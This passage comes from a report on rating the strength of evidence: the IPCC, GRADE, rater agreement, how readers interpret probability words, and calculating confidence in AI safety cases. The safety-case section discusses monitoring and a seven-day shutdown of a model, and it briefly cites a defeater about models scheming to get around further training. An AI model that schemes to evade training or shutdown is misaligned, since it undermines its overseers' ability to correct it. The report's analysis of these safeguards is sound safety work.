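The 95% range then runs from the figure divided by U to the figure multiplied by U. Suppose U₀ is 1.05, and the scores add factors of 1.10 for a mediocre source, 1.20 for old data and 1.50 for data from a different technology. The other two factors are 1, so they have no effect. U is then about 1.58, and an estimate of 100 kg has a range of 63 to 158 kg. With data from the right technology, U would be only 1.24. Because the formula squares the logarithms, the result depends mostly on whether the largest factor is right.

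The original factors came from expert judgement. Ciroth and colleagues later estimated new ones from data by grouping figures by score and comparing the spread in each group with the spread in the best-scoring group. Unreliable sources and mismatched technology widened the spread more than the experts had assumed, so error ranges based on the old factors were probably too narrow for data with these problems. The new factors measure only how much figures differ from one another, so they miss any error that all the figures share.

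### Confidence and likelihood at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, has used verbal scales for both probability and the quality of evidence since 2001, but at first it mixed the two. In its 2001 report, "likely" meant a 66 to 90% chance, which the report called a "judgmental estimate of confidence" (quoted in Petersen). In 2007 the confidence scale had numbers too, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which readers could reasonably have confused with "likely".

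In 2010 an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, criticised IPCC authors for expressing high confidence in vague statements with little evidence behind them. New guidance that year removed the numbers from the confidence scale. Authors now judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They combine the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Likelihood is a separate scale of probabilities, on which "likely" means 66 to 100%. Authors may add a likelihood when they can quantify the uncertainty, normally if confidence is already high.

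Likelihood and confidence are easier to separate in principle than in the IPCC's reports. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that recent temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere were the highest for a thousand years. In 2013 it judged that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period there in 1,400 years, and added "medium confidence". The 2013 statement gives readers more information, but it is unclear how they should combine the two ratings. It could mean that the probability is at least 66% and the evidence for that figure is middling, or that the middling evidence is a reason to doubt that the probability is as high as 66%.

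Aven and Renn reviewed the guidance and the reports of 2013 and 2014, and found that the IPCC had not defined its concepts precisely enough. They recommended a broader definition of risk, in line with the approach that separates probability from the knowledge behind it. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill proposed combining the two scales by having authors give several probability ranges for the same claim, each with its own level of confidence. For example, authors might have medium confidence that a probability is between 66 and 100%, and high confidence that it is between 50 and 100%. A government that needed to be cautious could use the wider range. This gives the confidence rating a definite use, but authors would have to defend several ranges where they now struggle to agree on one.

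Dutch participants in a study by Wardekker and colleagues noticed a related problem in a graph modelled on one in the IPCC's reports. The graph labels each influence on the climate with a level of scientific understanding. Participants found the label useful, but said it suggested that poor understanding goes with wide error bars, which is not always true.

### How GRADE rates medical evidence

GRADE, the system that the World Health Organization and many other medical bodies use, gives raters less freedom. They rate the evidence separately for each outcome of a treatment, such as deaths or side effects, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens to people, normally starts at low.

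Raters then lower the rating for any of five reasons: flaws in how the researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, evidence that is only indirectly relevant, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. A serious problem lowers it by one level and a very serious one by two. For example, suppose several small trials of a drug for brittle bones measured bone density instead of fractures. Raters might take off one level for imprecision and another for indirectness, leaving the evidence rated low. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

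| | IPCC confidence | GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| What authors rate | A finding in a report | The estimated effect of a treatment on one outcome |
| Starting point | None | The design of the studies |
| Expert agreement | Half of the rating | Not a criterion, although conflicting results count against the evidence |
| How the parts combine | By judgement | By moving up or down for listed reasons |
| Link to action | None | A separate grade for the strength of the recommendation |

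GRADE's main advantage is that a critic can see where the raters took off a level and challenge that step. It is also less severe than the Flage and Aven rule, because one serious fault lowers the rating but doesn't determine it. Its main drawback is that evidence from anything other than randomised trials starts at low. Nobody can run a randomised trial of global warming or a rare catastrophe, so nearly all the evidence on such subjects would start there, and the ratings would do little to distinguish good studies from bad ones.

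### When ratings affected decisions

Medicine has the clearest link between evidence ratings and decisions, because the same panel often rates the evidence and writes the recommendation. Even so, Alexander and colleagues found that more than half of the strong recommendations in WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 were based on evidence rated low or very low. Some of these may be justified, for instance when a patient will probably die without treatment and the treatment does little harm. In other cases, panels may have made up their minds regardless of the rating. GRADE at least makes the mismatch visible, so panels can be asked to explain it.

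Governments also act on weak evidence without rating it. In the 1970s, countries around the Mediterranean agreed on a plan against marine pollution that was based partly on ecological principles from unreliable computer simulations. Petersen thinks the countries could have been open about the uncertainty and still agreed on the same plan, and that this openness would have made the decision easier to defend if the simulations proved wrong. A rating can therefore be useful even when it doesn't change the decision, which makes its effect harder to measure.

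In the Dutch workshops, uncertainty mattered more to policymakers when a figure was close to a legal limit or policy target, when an error in one direction would be much worse than an error in the other, or when the subject was already controversial. Three-quarters of the survey respondents wanted the agency to say more about what the uncertainties meant for policy. When a target was about as likely to be met as missed, policymakers cared less about the exact probability than about how large the overshoot might be and how to limit it. A grade of "weak" beside an emissions figure is of little use to them unless the report also states whether the country could be breaking the law.

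Someone also needs the power and the motive to act on the rating. In 1999 the Dutch minister could offer money in return for outside reviews. In the nitrogen case, two committees advised against using a tool for permits, in much plainer words than "weak knowledge". Officials kept using it because it supplied a number that the courts and the permit system needed.

Much of this evidence is people's own accounts of how they used ratings. The Dutch studies and Taarup's review of the Danish profile did not compare decisions made with and without a rating of the evidence, and the Norwegian rules and ratings do not by themselves show that rating evidence had an effect. The study of WHO guidelines counted how often ratings and recommendations diverged, but it could not show what the panels would have recommended without ratings.

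## Experiments on how people assign and read evidence ratings

An evidence rating is useful only if different raters would give similar ratings and readers understand the rating as the raters intended. Researchers have tested both conditions in experiments, mostly with medical evidence, official statistics and climate forecasts.

### Do independent raters agree?

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same grade, but this can mislead when one grade is very common. Suppose two raters each grade 100 claims, and each calls 90 of them "weak" and 10 "moderate". Even if they handed out these grades at random, they would match on about 82 claims, because (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

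κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the raters match on 84 claims, κ is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On one common scale, values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The correction for chance could matter a great deal for strength-of-knowledge ratings of AI risk, since Flage and Aven's severe rule would probably grade most of the evidence as weak.

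*From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) measured how closely reviewers agreed when using GRADE, which rates medical evidence from high to very low. Two of four experienced reviewers independently graded the evidence in each of three research reviews, on bronchiolitis (a lung infection), torn shoulder tendons, and pain after hip fractures.

| | Bronchiolitis | Shoulder tendons | Hip fracture |
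|---|---|---|---|
| Number of assessments | 51 | 24 | 36 |
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency of results | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall quality | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

The decimals are kappas. The percentages are simple agreement, which Hartling and colleagues used when at least one reviewer had given every item the same grade. These percentages can mean very little. For example, one reviewer gave all 24 shoulder items the same overall grade, so the 58% is only how often the other reviewer chose that grade too.

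The reviewers agreed most on consistency, where they could often use a standard statistic for how much the studies' results differ. They agreed least on precision, which depends on how large an effect must be to matter to patients, because many areas of medicine have no accepted threshold. They also disagreed about when to use the lowest rating, because some reserved "very low" for cases with no evidence at all. These disagreements are more about the rules than about the evidence, and a team could settle many of them in writing before it starts. With only four reviewers, the study can't show how well other people would agree.

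Training and a fixed procedure seem to help raters agree. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013), raters did two training exercises and then graded the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. They agreed with each other more closely when they used GRADE, though some of the improvement could have come from looking at the same evidence a second time. Random pairs of raters then agreed on joint grades, which were no more reliable than the individual ones.

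Later results are mixed. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, one reviewer's GRADE ratings agreed with those of three colleagues with kappas of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Wu, Chung and colleagues compared GRADE with their own rating system in a randomised study, and reported that raters agreed with each other more when using theirs (*CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*).

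There is much less evidence about pedigree scores. Weidema (1998), in *Multi-user test of the Data Quality Matrix for product life cycle inventory*, had seven people score the same ten datasets with a matrix similar to ecoinvent's. They gave the same score in most cases and usually differed by only one step in the rest. This is encouraging, but most of that matrix concerns fairly factual matters, such as how old the data are. The study is therefore not an adequate test of NUSAP workshops, where experts also have to judge how rigorous a method is or how well a proxy fits.

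The trials of strength-of-knowledge methods described earlier, on a lifting operation and a nuclear plant, did not test reliability either. Testing it would require several teams to grade the same assessment independently. Until someone does this for AI risk reports, readers cannot know whether a grade of "moderate" reflects the evidence or the team that assigned it.

### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

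Two raters can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and both be wrong. If raters use a checklist that counts thousands of test runs as strong evidence, they will all grade the evidence as strong, even if the test is a poor proxy. More explicit rules can therefore raise agreement without improving the grades. Expert panels simulated with language models could have the same problem, because copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

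*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 national security officials. They gave the chances that various statements were true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, or that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a certain date. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), they were overconfident, and this was true of civilians and soldiers, men and women, and Americans and foreigners. Adding people from another of these groups to a panel would not have removed the bias, which researchers could detect only because the questions had answers that could be checked.

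Evidence ratings can rarely be checked against a correct answer. The closest substitute would be to record many ratings and see later whether estimates with "strong" evidence changed less than those with "weak" evidence. Developers who publish a risk report every few months could start recording them now, at least for capability estimates that later tests can check.

### Labels for the quality of evidence

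Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, tested whether readers notice such ratings. In two online experiments in autumn 2020, American adults saw a graphic that gave the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. They then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

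In the first experiment, 949 people saw the evidence described as either low or high. Those who saw "low" trusted the information less (4.11 versus 4.74), thought eye protection was less effective, and were less inclined to wear it. Using "quality of evidence" or "certainty of evidence" as the label made no difference to these answers, though people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

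The second experiment had 1,191 participants, and about a third of them saw no label.

| Average answer, from 1 to 7 | "Low" | No label | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear eye protection | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap in trust between people who saw "low" and people who saw no label had a d of 0.25. At that size, a random person who saw no label would be more trusting than a random person who saw "low" about 57% of the time. The differences in intention were too small to distinguish from chance.

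In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, average trust in evidence with no quality label was about two-thirds of the way from the average for evidence labelled "low" to the average for evidence labelled "high". They conclude that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. This slightly overstates the result, because the experiment was too small to rule out a real gap between no label and "high". Readers who saw no label still trusted the evidence more than readers who were told it was weak, so an organisation benefits from leaving out a poor rating.

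The experiments can't show whether readers reacted by the right amount, because nobody knows how much less they should have trusted the graphic. The experiments also tested a one-word rating with no reasons given for it, on people who had no decision to make for anyone else.

It is also unclear whether calling the evidence weak would raise or lower readers' estimates of a risk that a report claims is low. In the graphic, the evidence rating "low" made people doubt the benefit. If "the risk is low, but the evidence is weak" also made them doubt the claim, they would think the risk was higher than the report claims, which is the cautious response. They might instead take "weak evidence" to mean that there is little evidence of danger. A risk report can prevent this by naming the claim that the evidence is for, as in "we have only weak evidence that the model cannot do this".

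### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Organisations sometimes don't disclose uncertainty because they fear the public will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) used four online experiments with 4,249 people in total to test this fear. Participants read short news-style texts that contained a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

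Across the four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number (d = 0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it (d = 0.03). The sentence reduced trust in the number considerably more (d = 0.55) and slightly reduced trust in the people who produced it (d = 0.21). People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

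The team then ran an experiment in an article about unemployment on the live BBC News website. Among 1,531 readers, those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as those who saw only "3.9%". *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

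Readers may have disliked the sentence because it gave them no idea how far off the figure might be. A more informative sentence, such as "this figure leaves out people who work abroad", might do better, but these experiments did not test one, so they don't show that numbers are better than words in general. They also concern the range around a number, not the quality of the evidence behind it. Schneider and colleagues' "low" label affected trust in the information somewhat more than a range did.

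When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around a number, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. Readers noticed the range but apparently could not tell whether it was wide. A range is easier to use beside a reference point, such as an organisation's limit for acceptable risk.

### How readers interpret probability words

Developers usually give their risk ratings in words, and most of the research on such words comes from climate science. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study with almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. They read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each one expressed.

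In every sample, people's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even though participants had its table of definitions. Most of them took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", roughly doubled the share of answers within the official range. That share rose from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". So a definition in the sentence works better than one in a table, but about two-thirds of answers still fell outside the printed range.

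In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) suggest redefining the terms to match how people already use them. Ranges based on American answers matched about 40% of British and Australian ones, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. Some of this gain comes simply from the new ranges for the extreme terms being wider, since a wider range includes more answers. That could be a serious drawback for catastrophic risks, because the difference between 5% and 0.1% matters enormously and a broader "very unlikely" would do even less to express it.

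The choice of word can also change what readers think of the evidence. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "it is unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. British participants took both to mean a probability of roughly 15 to 25%. But when 802 of them read an IPCC forecast about global warming reaching 3 °C, those who saw "unlikely" estimated, on average, that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree with the forecast. The average was 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability".

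In another of the experiments, with 414 people, "unlikely" also made a forecast of rising temperatures seem less well supported by evidence (d = 0.77). The effect was much smaller, and not statistically significant, for a forecast about rainfall, and it disappeared for forecasts of temperatures higher than participants expected.

These readers had no separate rating of the evidence, so they seem to have inferred its strength from the probability word. "A catastrophe is unlikely" and "there is a small probability of catastrophe" may give different impressions of how much a developer knows, even if the developer means the same thing by both. An explicit rating might correct this, but Juanchich and colleagues did not test one.

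### Probability and confidence in intelligence analysis

American intelligence agencies try to separate how probable a judgement is from how confident their analysts are in it, which they rate as low, moderate or high. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, show what can go wrong when the distinction is unclear. In 2002 the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. This could have meant that the claim was 90% likely to be true, or that it was only about 60% likely and most analysts thought it more likely true than not. There was little discussion at the time of which meaning was intended.

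The distinction was clearer in 2007, when Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme. But the agency could not find the rest of it, so he gave the judgement with low confidence. By Hayden's account, Bush decided not to attack because his policy required an imminent threat, and low confidence made it hard to justify calling the threat imminent. Bush also had time to wait, since analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon.

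Friedman and Zeckhauser think that "confidence" combines three separate things:

- how reliable the available evidence is
- how much reasonable people could disagree about the probability
- how much the estimate might change with further study

The last of these is close to what philosophers call resilience, except that it also depends on how much time and money there is for more research. A judgement based on poor evidence can still be unlikely to change if nobody can get better evidence before the decision is due.

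A survey of 223 military officers and civilian officials at the National War College in Washington tested whether officials use these distinctions. Each respondent read three scenarios, each requiring a decision, such as whether to raid a compound where hostages might be held. The stated probability that the hostages were there was either 60% or 75%, and the text varied each of the three kinds of confidence at random.

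All three affected the officials' answers. When analysts thought further study would not change their estimate, support for gathering more information averaged 4.31 out of 7 if they agreed with one another and 5.01 if they disagreed. When further study could change the estimate, support was about 5.2 or 5.3 whether or not they agreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this a sensible way to decide. But officials seem to gain little by waiting for information that is not expected to change anything, so some may have used delay to avoid a disputed choice.

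The reliability of the evidence, the factor closest to a strength-of-knowledge rating, had its greatest effect on whether officials thought the action would be hard to defend in public. Its effect on their support for the action narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). If this carries over, a rating of "weak" may change how officials justify a decision more than which decision they make.

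In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated their confidence in the same three ways. They gave all three ratings the same score only 17% of the time, and their scores differed between questions in consistent ways. For example, they thought they had unusually little reliable evidence about whether al-Qaeda's leader would be killed or captured that year. So untrained people can tell the three kinds of confidence apart, though the experiment did not check whether their ratings were accurate.

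Participants in both experiments saw each idea spelled out in its own sentence. Intelligence reports usually express confidence in a single word, which people may not distinguish from the probability. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked scientists writing IPCC reports what range of probabilities "likely" and "very unlikely" covered. The scientists gave wider ranges, closer to 50%, when the same word came with "medium confidence" instead of "high confidence". For "likely", 50% of their ranges fell within the official range when the word came with high confidence, compared with 18% when it came with medium confidence.

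Many of these scientists let one scale affect the other, even though they were supposed to use both in their own reports. Earlier research cited by Kause and colleagues found that some IPCC authors treat the scales as interchangeable, although under the guidance the scales are separate and authors should normally have high confidence before stating a likelihood. The survey relied on volunteers, many of whom skipped questions. Even so, if authors read the ratings this way, other readers probably will too.

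### Designing a rating for AI risk reports

None of these experiments set out to recruit AI executives or regulators, so any advice for AI risk reports is an inference. The War College officials are the closest match because they make serious decisions based on other people's analysis, but the decisions in the survey were hypothetical and the officials had nothing to lose. An AI executive who reads that the evidence for a model's safety is weak may also know that a delay would cost the company a lot of money. A regulator, unlike a member of the public looking at a graphic, can question the developer and demand more tests.

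With that reservation, the experiments support some fairly easy changes. A report should say where its evidence is weak, because readers otherwise tend to assume it is stronger. It should print a probability range beside words such as "very low" each time they matter, not only in a glossary. Separate sentences on the quality of the evidence, the extent of disagreement and the likely effect of more research would probably be clearer than a single confidence level. At least two people should grade the evidence independently before they discuss it, and the report should publish each person's grade, since a joint grade hides how much they differed.

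Raters should also give reasons with each grade. The case for this is indirect, because none of these experiments compared labels with and without reasons. Hartling and colleagues could trace many of the disagreements between reviewers to different readings of the rules only because they examined how each reviewer had reached a grade. Readers would also learn from the reasons what kind of weakness the evidence has, which they could not learn from the vague sentence in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments.

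Researchers could test most of this by giving regulators and members of company safety boards the same risk report with the evidence rated weak, rated strong or not rated, and with and without reasons for the rating. Participants would then say whether they would approve the model's release. A few hundred participants would be enough to detect a moderate effect, but probably not one as small as those in the public health experiments.

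## Calculating confidence in AI safety cases and risk models

A safety case for an AI model may depend on dozens of claims. A reader who has a rating for each claim still has to judge the whole argument, and some researchers have tried to calculate a probability that the whole argument holds. In February 2025 Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of Goemans and colleagues' template for arguing that a model cannot do serious harm through cyberattacks.

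They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that first appeared in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe three perspectives on a case, which Barrett and colleagues treat as stages. Developers first build the positive case, in which every step needs a "side-claim" stating why the step is valid. They and outside critics then look for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, they record the doubts that remain and decide whether the risk from each is acceptable. The goal is an "indefeasible" case, where no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Assessors may attach probabilities only to a case that has already passed the logical checks. (Arcadia Impact, which organised the 2025 trial, later used the same method to review Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, as Rushby notes.)

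Assessors cannot use logic to prove the evidence at the bottom of a safety case, so they have to weigh it. They compare the probability of a claim C before and after seeing the evidence E, for example with the measure log[P(C|E)/P(C)]. If a test raises the probability from 90% to 92%, it has added little, even though 92% is high. Assurance 2.0 names this measure after Keynes, but Keynes used "weight" to mean the amount of evidence, not how far it moved the probability. If the evidence is weighty enough, assessors treat the claim as true in the argument. Barrett and colleagues found no guidance on how weighty the evidence must be.

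### The seven-day shutdown claim

Nobody can test a model for kinds of cyberattack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on the developer noticing a new kind of attack and reacting in time. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part of the argument into a claim that the developer can detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. They divided that claim into three smaller ones: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the developer shuts the model down within one more day.

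Each of the three activities needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is good enough, for instance that a shutdown drill was realistic. These make six components, and the seventh is a side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues chose hypothetical confidence levels for all seven.

| Component | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: evidence | 60% | 40% |
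| Detection: side-claim | 80% | 20% |
| Revision: evidence | 90% | 10% |
| Revision: side-claim | 90% | 10% |
| Shutdown: evidence | 80% | 20% |
| Shutdown: side-claim | 70% | 30% |
| No delay between activities | 80% | 20% |

Assurance 2.0 had two rules for combining these figures. The product rule multiplies the confidence levels, which gives 17%. The sum-of-doubts rule subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so it gives a confidence of zero.

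Barrett and colleagues then calculated how much confidence each component would need for an overall confidence of 95%. If all seven components have equal confidence, each needs about 99.3% under either rule, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952 and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%.

A confidence of 99.3% means expecting to be wrong about once in 140 such judgements. That seems hard to justify for a claim such as "this company will switch off a profitable model within a day". A complete safety case would also be much longer, and with 50 components at 99.3% each, the product rule gives only 70%. Even 95% may be too low for the most serious harms, although under the flawed-argument formula of Ord and colleagues, a 5% chance that an argument fails is not a 5% chance of catastrophe.

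### What the two rules assume

Both rules assume that the main claim holds only if every component does, which isn't quite true of the seven-day claim. If monitoring took two days to detect an attack but staff revised the safety case in four, the developer could still meet the deadline.

The product rule also assumes that the components are independent. But the same overstretched team might be responsible for monitoring, revision and shutdown, so all three would tend to fail together. Suppose confidence in each of the seven components is 95%, and they either all hold or all fail. Confidence in the whole would then be 95%, but the product rule would give 70%.

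The sum-of-doubts rule gives a safe minimum for confidence whether or not the components are independent, because the chance that at least one fails can never exceed the sum of their individual chances of failing. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) confirms this for correlated claims. Barrett and colleagues are therefore mistaken in saying that this rule needs independence too.

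A more practical problem is that both rules penalise thoroughness. Every doubtful side-claim a developer includes lowers the total, so a developer could raise it by leaving some out. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

### Separate arguments for the same claim

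If a developer has two arguments for the same claim and either would be enough, the claim is in doubt only if both fail. If the arguments are independent, each needs only about 78% confidence to give 95% together, because 0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05. If each argument has seven components, as in the trial, every component needs about 96.4% confidence instead of 99.3%. That allows a little over one error in 30 instead of one in 140, which is still demanding but easier to defend.

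Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their two original rules for general use, partly because the rules do not account for such differences in structure. They now choose a formula based on how the parts of an argument are related. In one of their examples, engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate analysis. Multiplying the doubts gives 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

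This depends on the two methods failing independently, which is a side-claim. If the engineers are only 90% sure of it, the formula multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gives about 89.5%. That is less than the 95% they had from testing alone, which can't be right if only independence is in doubt, because they would still have the 95% even if the second method added nothing. Allowing for this gives at least (0.9 × 99.5%) + (0.1 × 95%), or about 99%.

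Independence matters most when the individual arguments are weak. Two arguments that each give 49% confidence give 74% together if they are independent. Without assuming independence, the combined confidence could be anywhere from 49%, if they remove the same doubts, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones.

### A panel of language models

All these formulas need a probability for each piece of evidence. The Delphi method is an established way to get these probabilities. Experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no access to a panel of human experts, so they simulated one with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The panel answered each question for up to five rounds, stopping early if its estimates had a standard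 deviation below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers had changed least between rounds.

They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All the questions appeared after the model's training data ended and had known answers by the time of the test. Although Metaculus's human forecasters had more recent information, the panel was better calibrated, which means that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

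Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. If 40% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which events are more likely. The panel's forecasts were also less extreme than the human ones, which tends to help calibration when the humans are overconfident.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. Seven of the answers fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for models scheming to get around further training, was 19%. When they repeated the process ten times, the answers for each defeater had a standard deviation of only four to seven percentage points.

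They see this consistency as an advantage, because an outsider could repeat the procedure and get nearly the same figure. But it reflects how steadily GPT-4o-mini answers, not how much anyone knows about the defeaters. All 50 copies also have the same gaps in their knowledge. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so its answers could not reflect later work on scheming, such as the simulations by Lynch and colleagues.

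The Metaculus test is also a poor guide to these questions, because a defeater such as "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" lacks the deadline and definite answer that Metaculus questions have. The template also doesn't describe a particular company whose records could settle it. Barrett and colleagues themselves expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from language models.

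### Subjective logic

A single probability can't show whether the panel had a lot of conflicting evidence or none at all. Subjective logic keeps these cases apart by splitting an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If an assessor has r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, then

belief = r/(r + s + W), disbelief = s/(r + s + W), uncertainty = W/(r + s + W).

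W controls how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence arrives, and is usually 2. An opinion also has a base rate, often 0.5, which is the probability the assessor would give with no evidence. To turn an opinion into an ordinary probability, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the belief.

| | No evidence | 49 results for, 49 against |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0 | 0.49 |
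| Disbelief | 0 | 0.49 |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 0.02 |
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after ten more results, all favourable | 92% | 55% |

These opinions correspond to the beta distributions used earlier for the valve and the software. The first is Beta(1, 1) and the second is Beta(50, 50). Ordinary probability can therefore represent everything that subjective logic does here, but subjective logic shows the lack of evidence as a separate number, and its opinions are easier to combine than the distributions.

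The base rate needs to be checked, because an assessor who set it at 0.99 would report a 99% probability that a model was safe even with no evidence. Readers would notice the lack of evidence only if the report also gave the uncertainty.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to carry such opinions through a whole safety case. Each claim, assumption and piece of evidence gets an opinion, and so does each link between them. For each link, assessors judge how likely the conclusion would be if the premise were true, and if the premise were false. For the earlier hacking test with ten thousand runs, most of the uncertainty would lie in the link from the score to real attacks, and the calculation would carry that uncertainty up to the main claim.

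Assessors also have to say whether their sources are independent. Suppose two teams each report eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones, which gives each a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If the teams ran separate tests, "cumulative fusion" pools all 16 results and the uncertainty falls to 0.11. If they read the same test logs, pooling would count the same evidence twice, so assessors use "averaging fusion", which leaves the uncertainty at 0.2.

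Herd and colleagues also describe two ways to handle an assumption. Assessors can leave a claim conditional on it, much like writing P(A|K), so that readers still see the condition beside the main claim. Or they can combine the claim with their opinion of the assumption, and mark the assumption as used so that nobody discounts for it again higher in the argument. This prevents one kind of double counting, but it doesn't help assessors decide how many "pieces of evidence" an expert's hunch should count as.

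### Counterexamples and a simpler alternative

Researchers had proposed many ways to calculate confidence before these. In 2017 Graydon and Holloway reviewed such methods and produced counterexamples in which the methods gave implausible results. According to Barrett and colleagues, the 2017 review also found that proponents usually illustrated a method with an example instead of testing it by experiment or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

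A weighted average of confidence can stay high even when the overall safety claim is false. As an illustration (not one of Graydon and Holloway's cases), suppose a system faces three groups of hazards, which account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and assessors are 90%, 95% and 80% confident that it can handle them. The weighted average is 90.5%. If tests then show that the system always fails on the third group, confidence for that group drops to zero and the claim that the system handles every hazard is false, but the average only falls to 82.5%.

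Bloomfield and Rushby use weighted averages for some arguments, but say that their new method is unaffected by Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They insist that assessors check the logic first, which would catch this example because assessors would reject the case before calculating anything. But the calculation itself would add no protection for the reader.

Many practitioners are sceptical too. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Barrett and colleagues report that 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. One alternative the study describes is to count how many doubts, or "defeaters", developers have resolved, so "6 out of 8" means they have resolved six of the eight they found.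 This count is easy to check, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

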